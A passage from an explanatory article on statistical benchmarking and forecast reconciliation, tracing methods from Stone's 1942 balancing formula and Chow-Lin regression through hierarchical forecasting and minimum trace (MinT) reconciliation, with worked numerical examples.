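| Year 2 | −1.65 | −2.35 | −2.35 | −1.65 |
| Year 3 | −0.24 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 1.88 |

The largest jump is now 1.41. *Interpolation and Distribution*, a guide from the econometric software maker Estima, associates Chow and Lin's procedure with an assumption between these two, that a fixed fraction of each error persists into the next quarter. Later variants assume a random walk, or a random walk whose shocks also persist. Estima sees no practical need for anything more elaborate, because the requirement to hit the annual totals dominates the short-term pattern of the errors.

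The choice of assumption about the errors matters more for extrapolation. Suppose cement deliveries in the first quarter of year 4 are 12.5, for which the regression gives output of 25. The estimate stays at 25 if the errors are independent, but rises to 26.88, over 7 percent higher, if they follow a random walk, because the last correction then carries forward. There is no annual total yet with which to check which estimate is closer.

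A good annual fit can also hide timing errors in the regression's quarterly estimates. Builders may buy cement one quarter and use it the next. Annual deliveries would still track annual output closely, and the quarterly estimates would still add up to the annual total, but they would put the work in the wrong quarter.

### Sums across series and over time

A statistical office usually has several such series, and their quarterly values may have to add up to a quarterly total as well. For example, two industries might have preliminary output of 10 and 15 in every quarter, while annual sources put their output at 44 and 60 for the year. A separate source puts their combined output at 25, 25, 26 and 28 in the four quarters.

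If an office splits each quarter's gap equally between the two industries, the first industry's figures become 10, 10, 10.5 and 11.5. These sum to 42 instead of 44, and the second industry's sum is 2 too high. Imposing all the sums together avoids this. If the errors are independent and equally variable, least squares gives 10.5, 10.5, 11 and 12 for the first industry and 14.5, 14.5, 15 and 16 for the second. The six sums impose only five independent constraints, because the two annual totals and the four quarterly totals must both add up to 104.

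In 1982, Nicola Rossi wrote about estimating separate series when their aggregate is known. In 1990, Tommaso Di Fonzo extended Chow and Lin's regression so that a single calculation satisfies both the annual totals for each series and the quarterly totals across series. Di Fonzo and Marini discuss the corresponding extension of Denton's method. For large systems, the IMF suggests an approximation that takes less computation. The compiler first benchmarks each series separately, then balances the quarters one year at a time. In the 2010s, forecasters began to require forecasts, including those of GDP, to meet both kinds of total.

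### A forecast of 400 for a year that must total 410

Now suppose all four quarters are in the future. A series stands at 100 and follows a random walk, meaning that each quarter equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero. The best forecast for every quarter is therefore 100, and the year's forecast is 400. The forecaster then learns that the year must total 410.

It may seem natural to add 2.5 to each quarter. But the forecast for the first quarter can miss by only one shock, while the forecast for the fourth can miss by the sum of four. If each shock has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors is

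$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constraint is $C = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ with $r = 410$. The vector $WC'$ holds the row sums of $W$, which are 4, 7, 9 and 10. They add up to 30, which is $CWC'$, the variance of the error in the annual forecast. The 1942 formula therefore divides the missing 10 in the proportions 4:7:9:10:

| Quarter | Forecast | Variance | Adjustment | Adjusted | Variance afterwards |
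|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 | +1.33 | 101.33 | 0.47 |
| Second | 100 | 2 | +2.33 | 102.33 | 0.37 |
| Third | 100 | 3 | +3.00 | 103.00 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 100 | 4 | +3.33 | 103.33 | 0.67 |

Denton's original method gives these adjustments, because its $W$ is the covariance matrix of a random walk with a known starting point. Cholette removed that starting point for past data, but it belongs here because the forecaster has observed the value of 100 from which the series starts.

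The fourth quarter gets the largest adjustment, but growth is fastest at the start of the year. The implied quarterly shocks are 1.33, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. A first-quarter shock raises all four quarters, so it adds four times its own size to the annual total, while a fourth-quarter shock adds only its own size. An early rise is therefore the most probable way to reach a total of 410.

A series that tends to return to its average gives a different split. Guerrero and Peña work through a case in which half of each quarter's deviation from the average persists into the next quarter. The shares of the annual discrepancy compare as follows:

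| Share of deviation that persists | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Half | 19.1% | 27.4% | 28.9% | 24.6% |
| All (random walk) | 13.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

With half persistence, the middle quarters move most because their errors are the most closely related to those of the other quarters.

Guerrero and Peña also show that forecasters had long used the same formula under other names. When the first quarter's figure arrives, forecasters usually revise their later forecasts, which amounts to adjusting them under the constraint that the first quarter equals its observed value. Filling a gap in a past series works the same way, with constraints that hold every observation after the gap at its recorded value.

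### Exact totals and uncertain ones

Most of this work used ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. Cholette (1982), in *Prior Information and ARIMA Forecasting*, adjusted such forecasts to benchmarks from experts, from annual econometric models, or from optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. These benchmarks are themselves forecasts, so the forecaster needs a way to specify how much to trust them.

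Suppose the outside figure equals the true total plus an error that has variance $U$ and is unrelated to the model's errors. The formula becomes

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - WC'(CWC' + U)^{-1}(C\hat{y} - r).$$

The forecasts must meet the total exactly if $U$ is zero, and they hardly move if $U$ is very large. In the random-walk example, an outside forecast of 410 with a variance of 30 is as reliable as the model's own annual forecast, so the adjusted quarters sum to 405, midway between the two.

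Guerrero (1989), in *Optimal conditional ARIMA forecasts*, treated both cases. The example with an exact total was monthly lending by Mexico's banks in a year for which the forecaster already knew the annual amount. Alan Pankratz, also in 1989, allowed for uncertain outside information and extended the approach to several series at once. Trabelsi and Hillmer (1989), in *A Benchmarking Approach to Forecast Combination*, combined ARIMA forecasts with independent forecasts of some characteristic of the same series, such as its annual total. They too treated the outside figure as uncertain.

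De Alba (1993), in *Constrained forecasting in autoregressive time series models*, took a Bayesian approach that lets the forecaster express beliefs about the total as a probability distribution. Alvarez, Delrieu and Jareño (1997) also allowed uncertain constraints, which could come from an expert, an econometric model or an official target. They applied their method to Spanish consumer prices. Guerrero and Peña returned to exact constraints, such as an annual budget.

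In *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983) imposed exact values on a model of the whole American economy. The model was a vector autoregression with ten variables, each of which depended on past values of all ten. At the end of 1982, it forecast that real output would grow by 8.8 percent in 1983, with inflation of 5.9 percent and a Treasury bill rate of 8.7 percent. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, expected 4 percent growth, 4.7 percent inflation and a bill rate of 6.8 percent.

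Doan and colleagues asked what else would probably happen if the CBO was right. They required the model's forecasts to match the CBO's averages for growth, inflation and the bill rate in 1983 and 1984, and used the adjustment formula to find the most probable path for all ten variables. In the resulting forecast, money grew more slowly than in the unconstrained one, and stock prices did worse in most versions. The government deficit hardly differed, so the results did not support the idea that deficits explained the CBO's gloomier outlook.

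The CBO's averages were opinions, and Doan and colleagues treated them as exact only to trace their implications. They warned against reading the result as cause and effect. Slow money growth might hold back output, or financial markets might react early to weakness with another cause. The adjustment formula uses only the correlations between forecast errors, which are the same in both cases.

### Testing the total against the model

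Before imposing an outside total, a forecaster can use the test that Chen applied to the American accounts to check whether the total is plausible given the model. For a single total, the test statistic $K$ is the squared discrepancy divided by its variance. If the total is uncertain, the forecaster adds $U$ to that variance. If the errors are normal and the model and the total are both right, $K$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each independent constraint.

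In the random-walk example, $K = 10^2/30 = 3.33$. A value at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time, so the total of 410 just passes at the usual 5 percent level. If the typical quarterly shock were 2 instead of 1, $K$ would be 0.83. If it were 0.5, $K$ would be 13.3, and the forecaster should not believe both the model and the total. The adjusted quarters are the same in all three cases, so the forecaster cannot detect the conflict by looking at them.

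Now suppose the first quarter comes in at 100. The forecasts for the other three must rise by 10 in total, which raises their $K$ to 100/14 = 7.14. A value that large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. If the total is certain, the model must have missed a change, which Guerrero and Peña recommend modelling explicitly. A permanent shift in level from the second quarter would add 3.33 to each remaining quarter, whereas the random-walk formula adds 2.14, 3.57 and 4.29.

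In Guerrero and Peña's example, the forecast total is 0.35 and the required total is 3, which gives $K = 0.72$ and no sign of conflict. A required total of 5 would give $K = 2.20$, which passes at the 10 percent level. They report that it would give 3.25 and fail, but 3.25 is the value for a total of 6.

With several constraints, the choice of test can change the conclusion. Doan and colleagues took the square root of $K$ and compared it with one tail of a normal distribution, because they wanted the probability of outcomes that differed from the model's forecast in the CBO's direction. Their index was 4.4, 3.0 or 3.3, depending on how they estimated $W$, and they judged the CBO forecast implausible in every case. An index of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 percent.

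But the CBO forecast determined which direction they tested. The chi-squared test doesn't depend on a choice of direction, and with three averages in each of two years it has six degrees of freedom. An index of 3.0 then means $K = 9$, and a value at least that large would arise 17 percent of the time. Only the index of 4.4 fails at the 5 percent level. They estimated the $W$ behind the index of 3.0 from the model's past forecast errors, but the record contained only five separate four-year periods. A later test in *Restricted forecasting with VAR models* (Gomez and Guerrero, 2006) also covers several constraints jointly. The thesis *Some advances in restricted forecasting theory for multiple time series* splits that test into separate ones, so that a forecaster can see which constraint causes a rejection.

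Passing the test is weak evidence for a total, as Guerrero (2002) found in *Pronósticos con restricciones en series de tiempo univariadas* with Mexico's growth target for 2001. In December 2000, President Fox's new government proposed growth of 4.5 percent. Guerrero modeled the logarithm of quarterly GDP. Because the sum of four quarters is not a linear function of their logarithms, Guerrero applied the target to growth between the fourth quarters of 2000 and 2001, which is a difference of logarithms.

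With data to the third quarter of 2000, the model alone forecast growth of 6.0 percent, and the target passed easily, with $K = 0.40$. One quarter later, the model's forecast was 5.6 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 1.7 to 9.7 percent, so wide that almost any target a government might announce would have passed. Yet once Guerrero imposed the 4.5 percent target as exact, the interval for that year's growth shrank to zero, because the formula treats an exact constraint as certain.

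GDP in the first quarter of 2001 then fell below the model's 90 percent interval. With that figure included, the model alone forecast 3.4 percent. Guerrero replaced the official target with an uncertain one of 2.6 percent and obtained a combined forecast of 2.8 percent. After another weak quarter, the model alone forecast 1.5 percent, and the combined forecast was 1.2 percent. The figures for the two quarters together failed the compatibility test, so the model was now as doubtful as the target.

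Guerrero concluded that the exercise justified lowering the target during the year. But the later combined forecasts contain less outside information than they appear to, because Guerrero set each new target at about three-quarters of the model's latest forecast, keeping the original ratio of 4.5 percent to 6.0 percent. The formula assumes that the target's errors are unrelated to the model's, but a target calculated from the model's forecast shares its errors.

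## 2007 to 2011: a regression for hierarchies

A finance ministry can tell a forecaster what next year's total must be, but most businesses have to forecast the total as well as the parts. One maker of disposable tableware, for example, wanted forecasts for all its paper plates, for each type of plate, and for each type at each outlet. A statistician who had worked for this company helped develop a new method for such problems. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, a working paper from Monash University in Australia (Hyndman, Ahmed and Athanasopoulos, 2007), proposed forecasting every series separately and then using a regression to make the forecasts add up. Han Lin Shang joined the three for the journal version (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2011).

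### A tree and its summing matrix

A country's employment might divide as follows:

- Country
  - North
    - Northern manufacturing
    - Northern services
  - South
    - Southern manufacturing
    - Southern services

This is a hierarchy, a set of series in which each upper-level series is the sum of the series below it. The four bottom-level series determine all seven. If $b$ holds those four and $y$ holds all seven in the order of country, north, south and then the bottom level, then

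$$y = Sb,$$

where $S$ is the summing matrix, with one row for each series and one column for each bottom-level series:

| | Northern manufacturing | Northern services | Southern manufacturing | Southern services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Northern manufacturing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern services | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Southern manufacturing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
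| Southern services | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row adds up all four bottom-level series, the next two each add up the series in one region, and the last four copy the bottom-level series.

Suppose the forecaster also wants national totals for manufacturing and services. Northern manufacturing then belongs both to the north and to national manufacturing, so no single tree can hold all nine series. Forecasters call this a grouped structure. It needs two more rows in $S$, (1, 0, 1, 0) for manufacturing and (0, 1, 0, 1) for services. Grouping can multiply the number of series. *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2014) has 111 series for Australian tourism divided by geography, and 555 when tourism is also divided by purpose of travel.

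Any list of numbers of the form $Sb$ is coherent, so $S$ expresses the same identities as $Cy = 0$. The tree has seven series and four free values, so it has three independent constraints, while the grouped version has five.

### Forecasting from a single level

Before 2007, forecasters usually made a hierarchy coherent by choosing one level and deriving the others from it:

- **Bottom-up:** forecast the four bottom-level series and add them up. This ignores any separate forecast of the country or the regions, where random changes in the parts may have cancelled out.
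- **Top-down:** forecast the country and divide the result by fixed shares, usually historical averages. This ignores everything particular to a region or industry, such as a seasonal pattern or a factory closure.
- **Middle-out:** forecast the two regions, add them up to get the country, and divide each region between its industries by fixed shares. This ignores the separate forecasts both above and below the regions.

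Hyndman and colleagues wrote all three methods as

$$\tilde{y} = SP\hat{y}.$$

The matrix $P$ turns the base forecasts into bottom-level forecasts, and $S$ adds these up. For bottom-up forecasting, $P$ keeps the last four base forecasts and drops the rest. For top-down forecasting, $P$ has the shares $p$ in its first column and zeros elsewhere.

This notation makes it easy to check for bias. Suppose the base forecasts are right on average, so that their mean is $S\beta$, where $\beta$ holds the expected values of the bottom-level series. The coherent forecasts then average $SPS\beta$, so they are unbiased for every possible $\beta$ only if $SPS = S$. Bottom-up forecasting satisfies this condition because $PS$ is the identity matrix. In top-down forecasting, $PS\beta$ is the expected total multiplied by the shares $p$, which equals $\beta$ only if the shares are exactly right.

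For example, suppose the north and south have each had half of a country's jobs on average, but the north is growing, and the expected split is now 60 jobs in the north and 40 in the south. A forecaster who correctly predicts the total of 100 and splits it using the historical shares will forecast 50 for each region. The north's forecast will be 10 too low on average, even though the base forecast of the total had no bias.

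The forecaster could instead take the shares from the base forecasts of the two regions. According to *11.2 Single level approaches*, a section of an online textbook from OTexts, this tends to work better than using historical shares. But it still leaves a small bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. If the forecast for the south is always 40 and the forecast for the north is 50 or 70 with equal probability, the north's average share is 59.6 percent, when it should be 60.

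Hyndman and colleagues concluded that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased, which is slightly too strong because fixed shares that happen to equal the expected ones cause no bias. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping later showed in *Understanding forecast reconciliation* (2021) how to derive unbiased forecasts for a whole hierarchy from base forecasts at any level. One way to keep the forecast of the total unchanged is to add to each regional forecast a fixed fraction of the difference between the total and the sum of the regional forecasts. If the base forecasts are unbiased, this difference averages zero, so adding part of it causes no bias.

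### Forecasts as data in a regression

Hyndman and colleagues wanted to use the forecasts from every level. They treated the base forecasts for one future date as observations and the expected bottom-level values as unknown coefficients:

$$\hat{y} = S\beta + \varepsilon.$$

Take the earlier figures of 95 for total spending, 70 for consumption and 20 for investment, now as base forecasts. The regression has three observations and two unknowns:

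$$95 = \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad 70 = \beta_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad 20 = \beta_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

*Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) proves that expectations based on the same information always add up, so it makes sense to write the expected values as $S\beta$. The term $\varepsilon$ contains the errors of the base forecasts.

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\varepsilon$, generalized least squares gives

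$$\hat{\beta} = (S'\Sigma^{-1}S)^{-1}S'\Sigma^{-1}\hat{y}, \qquad \tilde{y} = S\hat{\beta}.$$

The base forecasts can come from any model or from a manager's judgement. But nobody knows $\Sigma$, and in a hierarchy of 89 series it has 4,005 distinct variances and covariances.

Hyndman and colleagues avoided estimating it by assuming that the errors add up in the same way as the series. If the bottom-level errors have covariance matrix $\Omega$, then $\Sigma = S\Omega S'$. This matrix has no ordinary inverse, because the bottom-level errors determine all the others. They therefore used the Moore–Penrose inverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix:

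$$\Sigma^{\dagger} = S(S'S)^{-1}\Omega^{-1}(S'S)^{-1}S'.$$

Putting this in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes $S'\Sigma^{\dagger}S$ equal to $\Omega^{-1}$, and $\Omega$ then cancels:

$$\hat{\beta} = \Omega\,\Omega^{-1}(S'S)^{-1}S'\hat{y} = (S'S)^{-1}S'\hat{y}.$$

This is ordinary least squares, which gives every forecast the same weight. The calculation depends only on the structure of the hierarchy, so a forecaster can calculate the weights once and reuse them when new data arrive. Hyndman and colleagues called the result "remarkable".

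The assumption cannot be exactly true when the base forecasts need correcting, because if the errors added up, the forecasts would too. In the example, $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3$ must equal 95 − 70 − 20 = 5, but the assumption requires it to be zero. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was not exact but thought it approximately true for any reasonable set of base forecasts.

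However, the assumption does not justify equal weights if it holds only approximately. Errors that add up cancel out of every discrepancy, so the best way to divide a discrepancy depends only on the remaining errors, however small, and the assumption does not specify their variances. The article's formulas also imply that, under the assumption, the adjusted forecasts have the same covariance matrix as the base forecasts. Ordinary least squares would then not improve accuracy, and bottom-up forecasting would do equally well.

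### What happens to 95, 70 and 20

For this example,

$$S'S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S'\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 95 + 70 \\ 95 + 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 165 \\ 115 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is 71.67 for consumption and 21.67 for investment, which add up to 93.33. Each of the three numbers moves by 1.67, a third of the gap. *Hierarchical forecasting* describes these as the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts in ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

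Ordinary least squares adjusts the numbers equally, however reliable they are, whereas the 1942 formula, with the variances used earlier, moved consumption by only 0.56. Ordinary least squares can be applied without knowing $W$, but it lacks what Di Fonzo and Girolimetto call the distinctive feature of the generalized approach, its use of $W$.

Hyndman and colleagues wrote that their method "shares some similarities" with that of Stone, Champernowne and Meade, whose 1942 article the 2007 working paper had already cited. They also cited several studies by Weale, some with Solomos Solomou, on balancing British accounts. But they described this literature only as a way of writing the accounts as simultaneous equations, and did not discuss its use of reliabilities as weights. They did not cite Byron's work on large tables or Chow and Lin's regression. *Forecast Reconciliation*, a later review,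 does cite Chow and Lin, along with Rossi and Di Fonzo.

Hyndman and colleagues also faced a version of Byron's computing problem when hierarchies were large. Most entries of $S$ are zero, and software can exploit these zeros to reduce the computation. For example, a hierarchy with three successive levels of three-way splits has 40 series, and only 108 of the 1,080 entries in its $S$ are ones. For hierarchies that were still too large, they used an iterative method closely related to Byron's conjugate gradients.

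### Simulated series

Hyndman and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They generated eight bottom-level series from randomly chosen ARIMA models and added them up in pairs to get four series, then two, then one total. The shocks to related series were correlated. Each series had 100 observations. They fitted exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of the past, to the first 90 and forecast the last 10, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The average absolute errors were:

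| Level | Top-down | Bottom-up | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 56.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Two series | 268.1 | 31.6 | 28.7 |
| Four series | 214.6 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Eight series | 134.1 | 11.1 | 9.6 |

The regression was the most accurate for all 15 series, and the differences were statistically significant. Other patterns of correlation gave similar results. On average across the series, bottom-up errors were 1.12 times as large as the regression's. Top-down errors were about 10 times as large, although the article's text gives 1.25 times for the best top-down method.

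Top-down forecasting was unlikely to do well in this experiment because the artificial series could drift without limit, which made their past shares of the total poor predictors of their future shares. The shares of real regions or industries are usually steadier.

The table has no column for the unadjusted base forecasts, but it still gives their errors for the total and the bottom level, because top-down forecasting leaves the base forecast of the total unchanged and bottom-up forecasting leaves the bottom-level forecasts unchanged. Compared with the base forecasts, the regression reduced the error in the total by 16 percent, from 56.4 to 47.6, and the average bottom-level error by 13 percent. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, considered forecast combination a crucial reason for gains of this kind. The regression averages a direct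 forecast of each series with indirect forecasts from other levels, and their errors partly cancel.

### Australian tourism

The second test used the number of nights Australians spent travelling within the country, from a telephone survey of about 120,000 people a year. Hyndman and colleagues divided the national total into four purposes of travel, each purpose into seven states and territories, and each state or territory into its capital city and everywhere else. This gave 1 + 4 + 28 + 56 = 89 quarterly series.

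They fitted ARIMA models to data for 1998 to 2003, forecast up to eight quarters ahead, added a quarter of data, and repeated the process through 2009. This produced 24 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 17 at the longest. The average absolute errors, as percentages of the actual values, were:

| Level | Top-down | Bottom-up | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.69 | 6.88 | 6.71 |
| Purpose of travel | 16.21 | 12.56 | 12.17 |
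| States and territories | 41.14 | 31.04 | 32.82 |
| Capital city or elsewhere | 50.48 | 41.68 | 45.22 |

The regression performed best at only one of the four levels. Top-down forecasting differed significantly from both other methods, but the regression and bottom-up forecasting did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.655). Hyndman and colleagues attributed the good bottom-up results to strong trends and seasonal patterns even in the smallest series, and expected bottom-up forecasting to do worse with noisier data.

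The regression left the national error of the base forecasts almost unchanged but raised their bottom-level error from 41.68 to 45.22 percent. The bottom-level results also varied widely with the horizon. The regression's error was 37.86 percent four quarters ahead, against 40.47 for bottom-up forecasting, but 50.68 against 42.72 five quarters ahead. Hyndman and colleagues concluded that their method outperformed existing ones and recommended it for routine use in business. The simulation supports that conclusion much better than the tourism data do.

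Percentage errors may also have been the wrong measure. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) argues that only measures based on squared errors make sense for coherent forecasts. Means, which minimise squared error, add up, but medians, which minimise absolute error, may not. If two independent shops each sell nothing with probability 0.6 and 10 items with probability 0.4, the mean is 4 for each shop and 8 for the two together. The median is 0 for each shop but 10 for the two together, so coherent forecasts cannot match all three medians. The simulation ranks the methods in the same order by squared error, but the article reports only percentage errors for tourism.

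### Equal weights for unequal series

Percentage errors do reveal a weakness of ordinary least squares, which moves large and small series by the same amount. Suppose the base forecasts are 900 visitors for a country and 600, 350 and 10 for its three regions. The regional forecasts add up to 60 more than the national one, so each of the four numbers moves by 15. The country rises to 915 and the regions fall to 585, 335 and −5. The forecasts now add up, but the smallest region has a negative number of visitors.

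Equal weights also usually give the direct forecast of the total too much influence. In a country with nine regions, ordinary least squares takes 90 percent of the adjusted total from the direct forecast and 10 percent from the sum of the regional forecasts. This would be right if all ten forecasts were equally reliable and their errors independent. But totals are larger than their parts and usually have larger errors. Suppose the errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for each region and 9 for the direct forecast. The sum of the regional forecasts then also has an error variance of 9. Averaging the two would reduce the variance to 4.5, while ordinary least squares reduces it only to 7.38.

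The textbook section *10.8 The optimal reconciliation approach* calls the assumption of equal error variances at every level unrealistic. It describes a simple alternative called structural scaling, which sets each error variance in proportion to the number of bottom-level series in the sum. In the nine-region example, this gives the correct equal shares. Like ordinary least squares, structural scaling needs no record of past errors, so it works even when managers supply the base forecasts. Ordinary least squares is still used, and *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) lists it among the standard methods.

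Even with more data, forecasters could not have estimated $\Sigma$ in the original regression. In *Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2015) showed that this matrix cannot be identified, because different versions of it fit the same evidence equally well. The errors in $\varepsilon$ are departures from the expected values $S\beta$, which nobody observes even afterwards, because outcomes also contain unpredictable shocks. Forecasters can observe $\varepsilon$ only through the discrepancies between base forecasts. In the spending example, a discrepancy with a variance of 9 is consistent with independent errors whose variances are 4, 1 and 4 for the total, consumption and investment, but also with variances of 3, 3 and 3. The first set would move consumption by 0.56 and the second by 1.67. Wickramasuriya and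 colleagues therefore based the weights on the errors of base forecasts against actual outcomes, which forecasters can measure.

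## 2015 to 2026: minimum-variance reconciliation and its identity with Stone's formula

Once forecasters based the weights on measurable forecast errors, they could ask which way of making forecasts add up leaves the smallest errors. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) answered this in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*. Their method, now called minimum trace reconciliation or MinT, is Stone's 1942 formula in different notation. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes MinT as the state of the art.

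### The smallest total error variance

Write the base forecasts as $\hat{y} = y + e$, where $y$ now holds the outcomes, $e$ the forecast errors and $W$ the covariance matrix of those errors. As in the 2011 method, the coherent forecasts are $\tilde{y} = SP\hat{y}$, and the condition $PS = I$ keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. The outcomes add up, so $y = Sb$ and $SPy = SPSb = Sb = y$. The errors of the coherent forecasts are therefore

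$$\tilde{y} - y = SP(y + e) - y = SPe,$$

and their covariance matrix is $SPWP'S'$. The diagonal of this matrix holds the error variance of each series. Mathematicians call the sum of a diagonal the trace, which gave the method its name. The forecaster wants the $P$ that makes the trace as small as possible while satisfying $PS = I$. The solution is

$$P^* = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}, \qquad \tilde{y} = S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\hat{y}.$$

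To prove this, write any other permitted matrix as $P = P^* + D$. Both $P$ and $P^*$ give the identity matrix when multiplied by $S$, so $DS = 0$. It follows that

$$P^*WD' = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'D' = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}(DS)' = 0.$$

The cross terms in $PWP'$ therefore vanish, which leaves

$$SPWP'S' = SP^*WP^{*\prime}S' + SDWD'S'.$$

The last matrix cannot have negative diagonal entries, so moving away from $P^*$ never lowers the variance of any series. $P^*$ therefore minimises the variance of each series as well as the sum of the variances, which is a stronger result than the name suggests.

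Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, explain why this matters for GDP forecasts. Giving the variance of GDP a larger weight in the sum does not change the reconciled forecasts, even if the forecaster cares more about GDP than about net exports, because the same set of forecasts contains the most accurate coherent forecast of each.

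Ando and Narita also shortened the original proof. Wickramasuriya and colleagues had replaced the trace with a lower bound, the sum of the bottom-level variances, found the $P$ that minimised the bound, and then had to show that the same $P$ minimised the trace. Ando and Narita instead attached Lagrange multipliers to the condition $PS = I$ and set the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero, which gives $P^*$ in a few lines.

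### Two forms of one formula

With $r = 0$, the 1942 formula is

$$\tilde{y} = \big[I - WC'(CWC')^{-1}C\big]\hat{y}.$$

Call the matrix in brackets $B$, and let $A = S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}$ be the matrix of 2019. They look different, but they are equal. Every set of numbers of the form $Sb$ satisfies the constraints, so $CS = 0$. The proof compares what $A$ and $B$ do to the columns of $S$ and to the columns of $WC'$:

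- $AS = S$, because $(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}$ cancels $S'W^{-1}S$. Also $BS = S$, because $CS = 0$.
- $AWC' = S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'C' = 0$, because $S'C' = (CS)'$. Also $BWC' = WC' - WC' = 0$.

With $m$ series, of which $n$ are at the bottom level, $S$ has $n$ columns and $WC'$ has $m - n$. These $m$ columns are linearly independent, because if $Sa = WC'c$, multiplying by $C$ gives $0 = CWC'c$, and since $CWC'$ is invertible, $c = 0$ and so $a = 0$. Every possible list of forecasts is therefore a combination of these columns. Multiplying any of the columns by $A$ or by $B$ gives the same result, so $A = B$.

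The earlier example makes a quick check. The base forecasts are 95 for the total, 70 for consumption and 20 for investment, with independent errors whose variances are 4, 1 and 4. In the summing-matrix form,

$$S'W^{-1}S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S'W^{-1}\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 93.75 \\ 28.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

and solving these two equations gives 70.56 for consumption and 22.22 for investment, which add up to 92.78. The constraint form gave the same three figures in the earlier balancing example, where the discrepancy was 5 and its variance 9.

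The summing-matrix form is convenient when the series are arranged in a tree. Each row of $P$ lists the weights on the base forecasts that produce one adjusted bottom-level forecast, so a user can see where that forecast came from. The constraint form solves one equation for each constraint. For a retailer with 10,000 products in 50 categories and one total, it solves 51 equations instead of solving for 10,000 product forecasts. It also works when the forecaster knows one number exactly, whereas the summing-matrix form requires the inverse of $W$, which does not exist when that number's variance is zero.

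Identities that do not form a single tree also favour the constraint form. GDP equals the sum of its spending components and the sum of its income components, but no common set of bottom-level series builds both. The balancing example with consumption, other spending, GDP, wages and profits has this structure. A forecaster can force it into the summing-matrix form by treating consumption, other spending and profits as the bottom level and writing wages as

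wages = consumption + other spending − profits.

This gives the same adjusted figures, but the choice of bottom level is arbitrary. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2022) sets out both forms for a larger case of this kind, with Australian GDP, 15 income series and 79 expenditure series.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

Stone's compilers had to guess $W$, but forecasters can calculate it from past errors if they have enough of them. They usually choose among these assumptions, shown with the number of variances and covariances that each requires for a hierarchy of 112 series:

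| Weights | Assumption about the errors | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same variance for every series, no correlation | 0 |
| Structural scaling | Variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in the sum | 0 |
| Diagonal | A separate variance for each series, no correlation | 112 |
| Full sample | Any variances and covariances | 6,328 |
| Shrinkage | As for the full sample, with covariances pulled towards zero | 6,328 |

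*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) notes that minimum trace reconciliation depends on $W$, which forecasters have to estimate. A full $W$ for 112 series has 6,328 distinct entries, and doubling the number of series roughly quadruples the count. Ten years of monthly data provide only 120 errors per series. If there are more series than past errors per series, the full-sample estimate of $W$ has no inverse, and *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) notes that the summing-matrix form requires one. The constraint form may still give an answer, because it inverts only $CWC'$. But with nearly as many constraints as observations, the estimated weights mostly fit chance patterns in the past errors.

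Shrinkage is a compromise between the diagonal and full-sample estimates. If $\hat{W}$ is the full-sample estimate, the forecaster uses

$$\lambda\,\text{diag}(\hat{W}) + (1 - \lambda)\hat{W},$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\text{diag}(\hat{W})$ keeps only the variances. Suppose two series have error variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, which is a correlation of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the variances stay the same and the covariance falls to 1.8, a correlation of 0.3.

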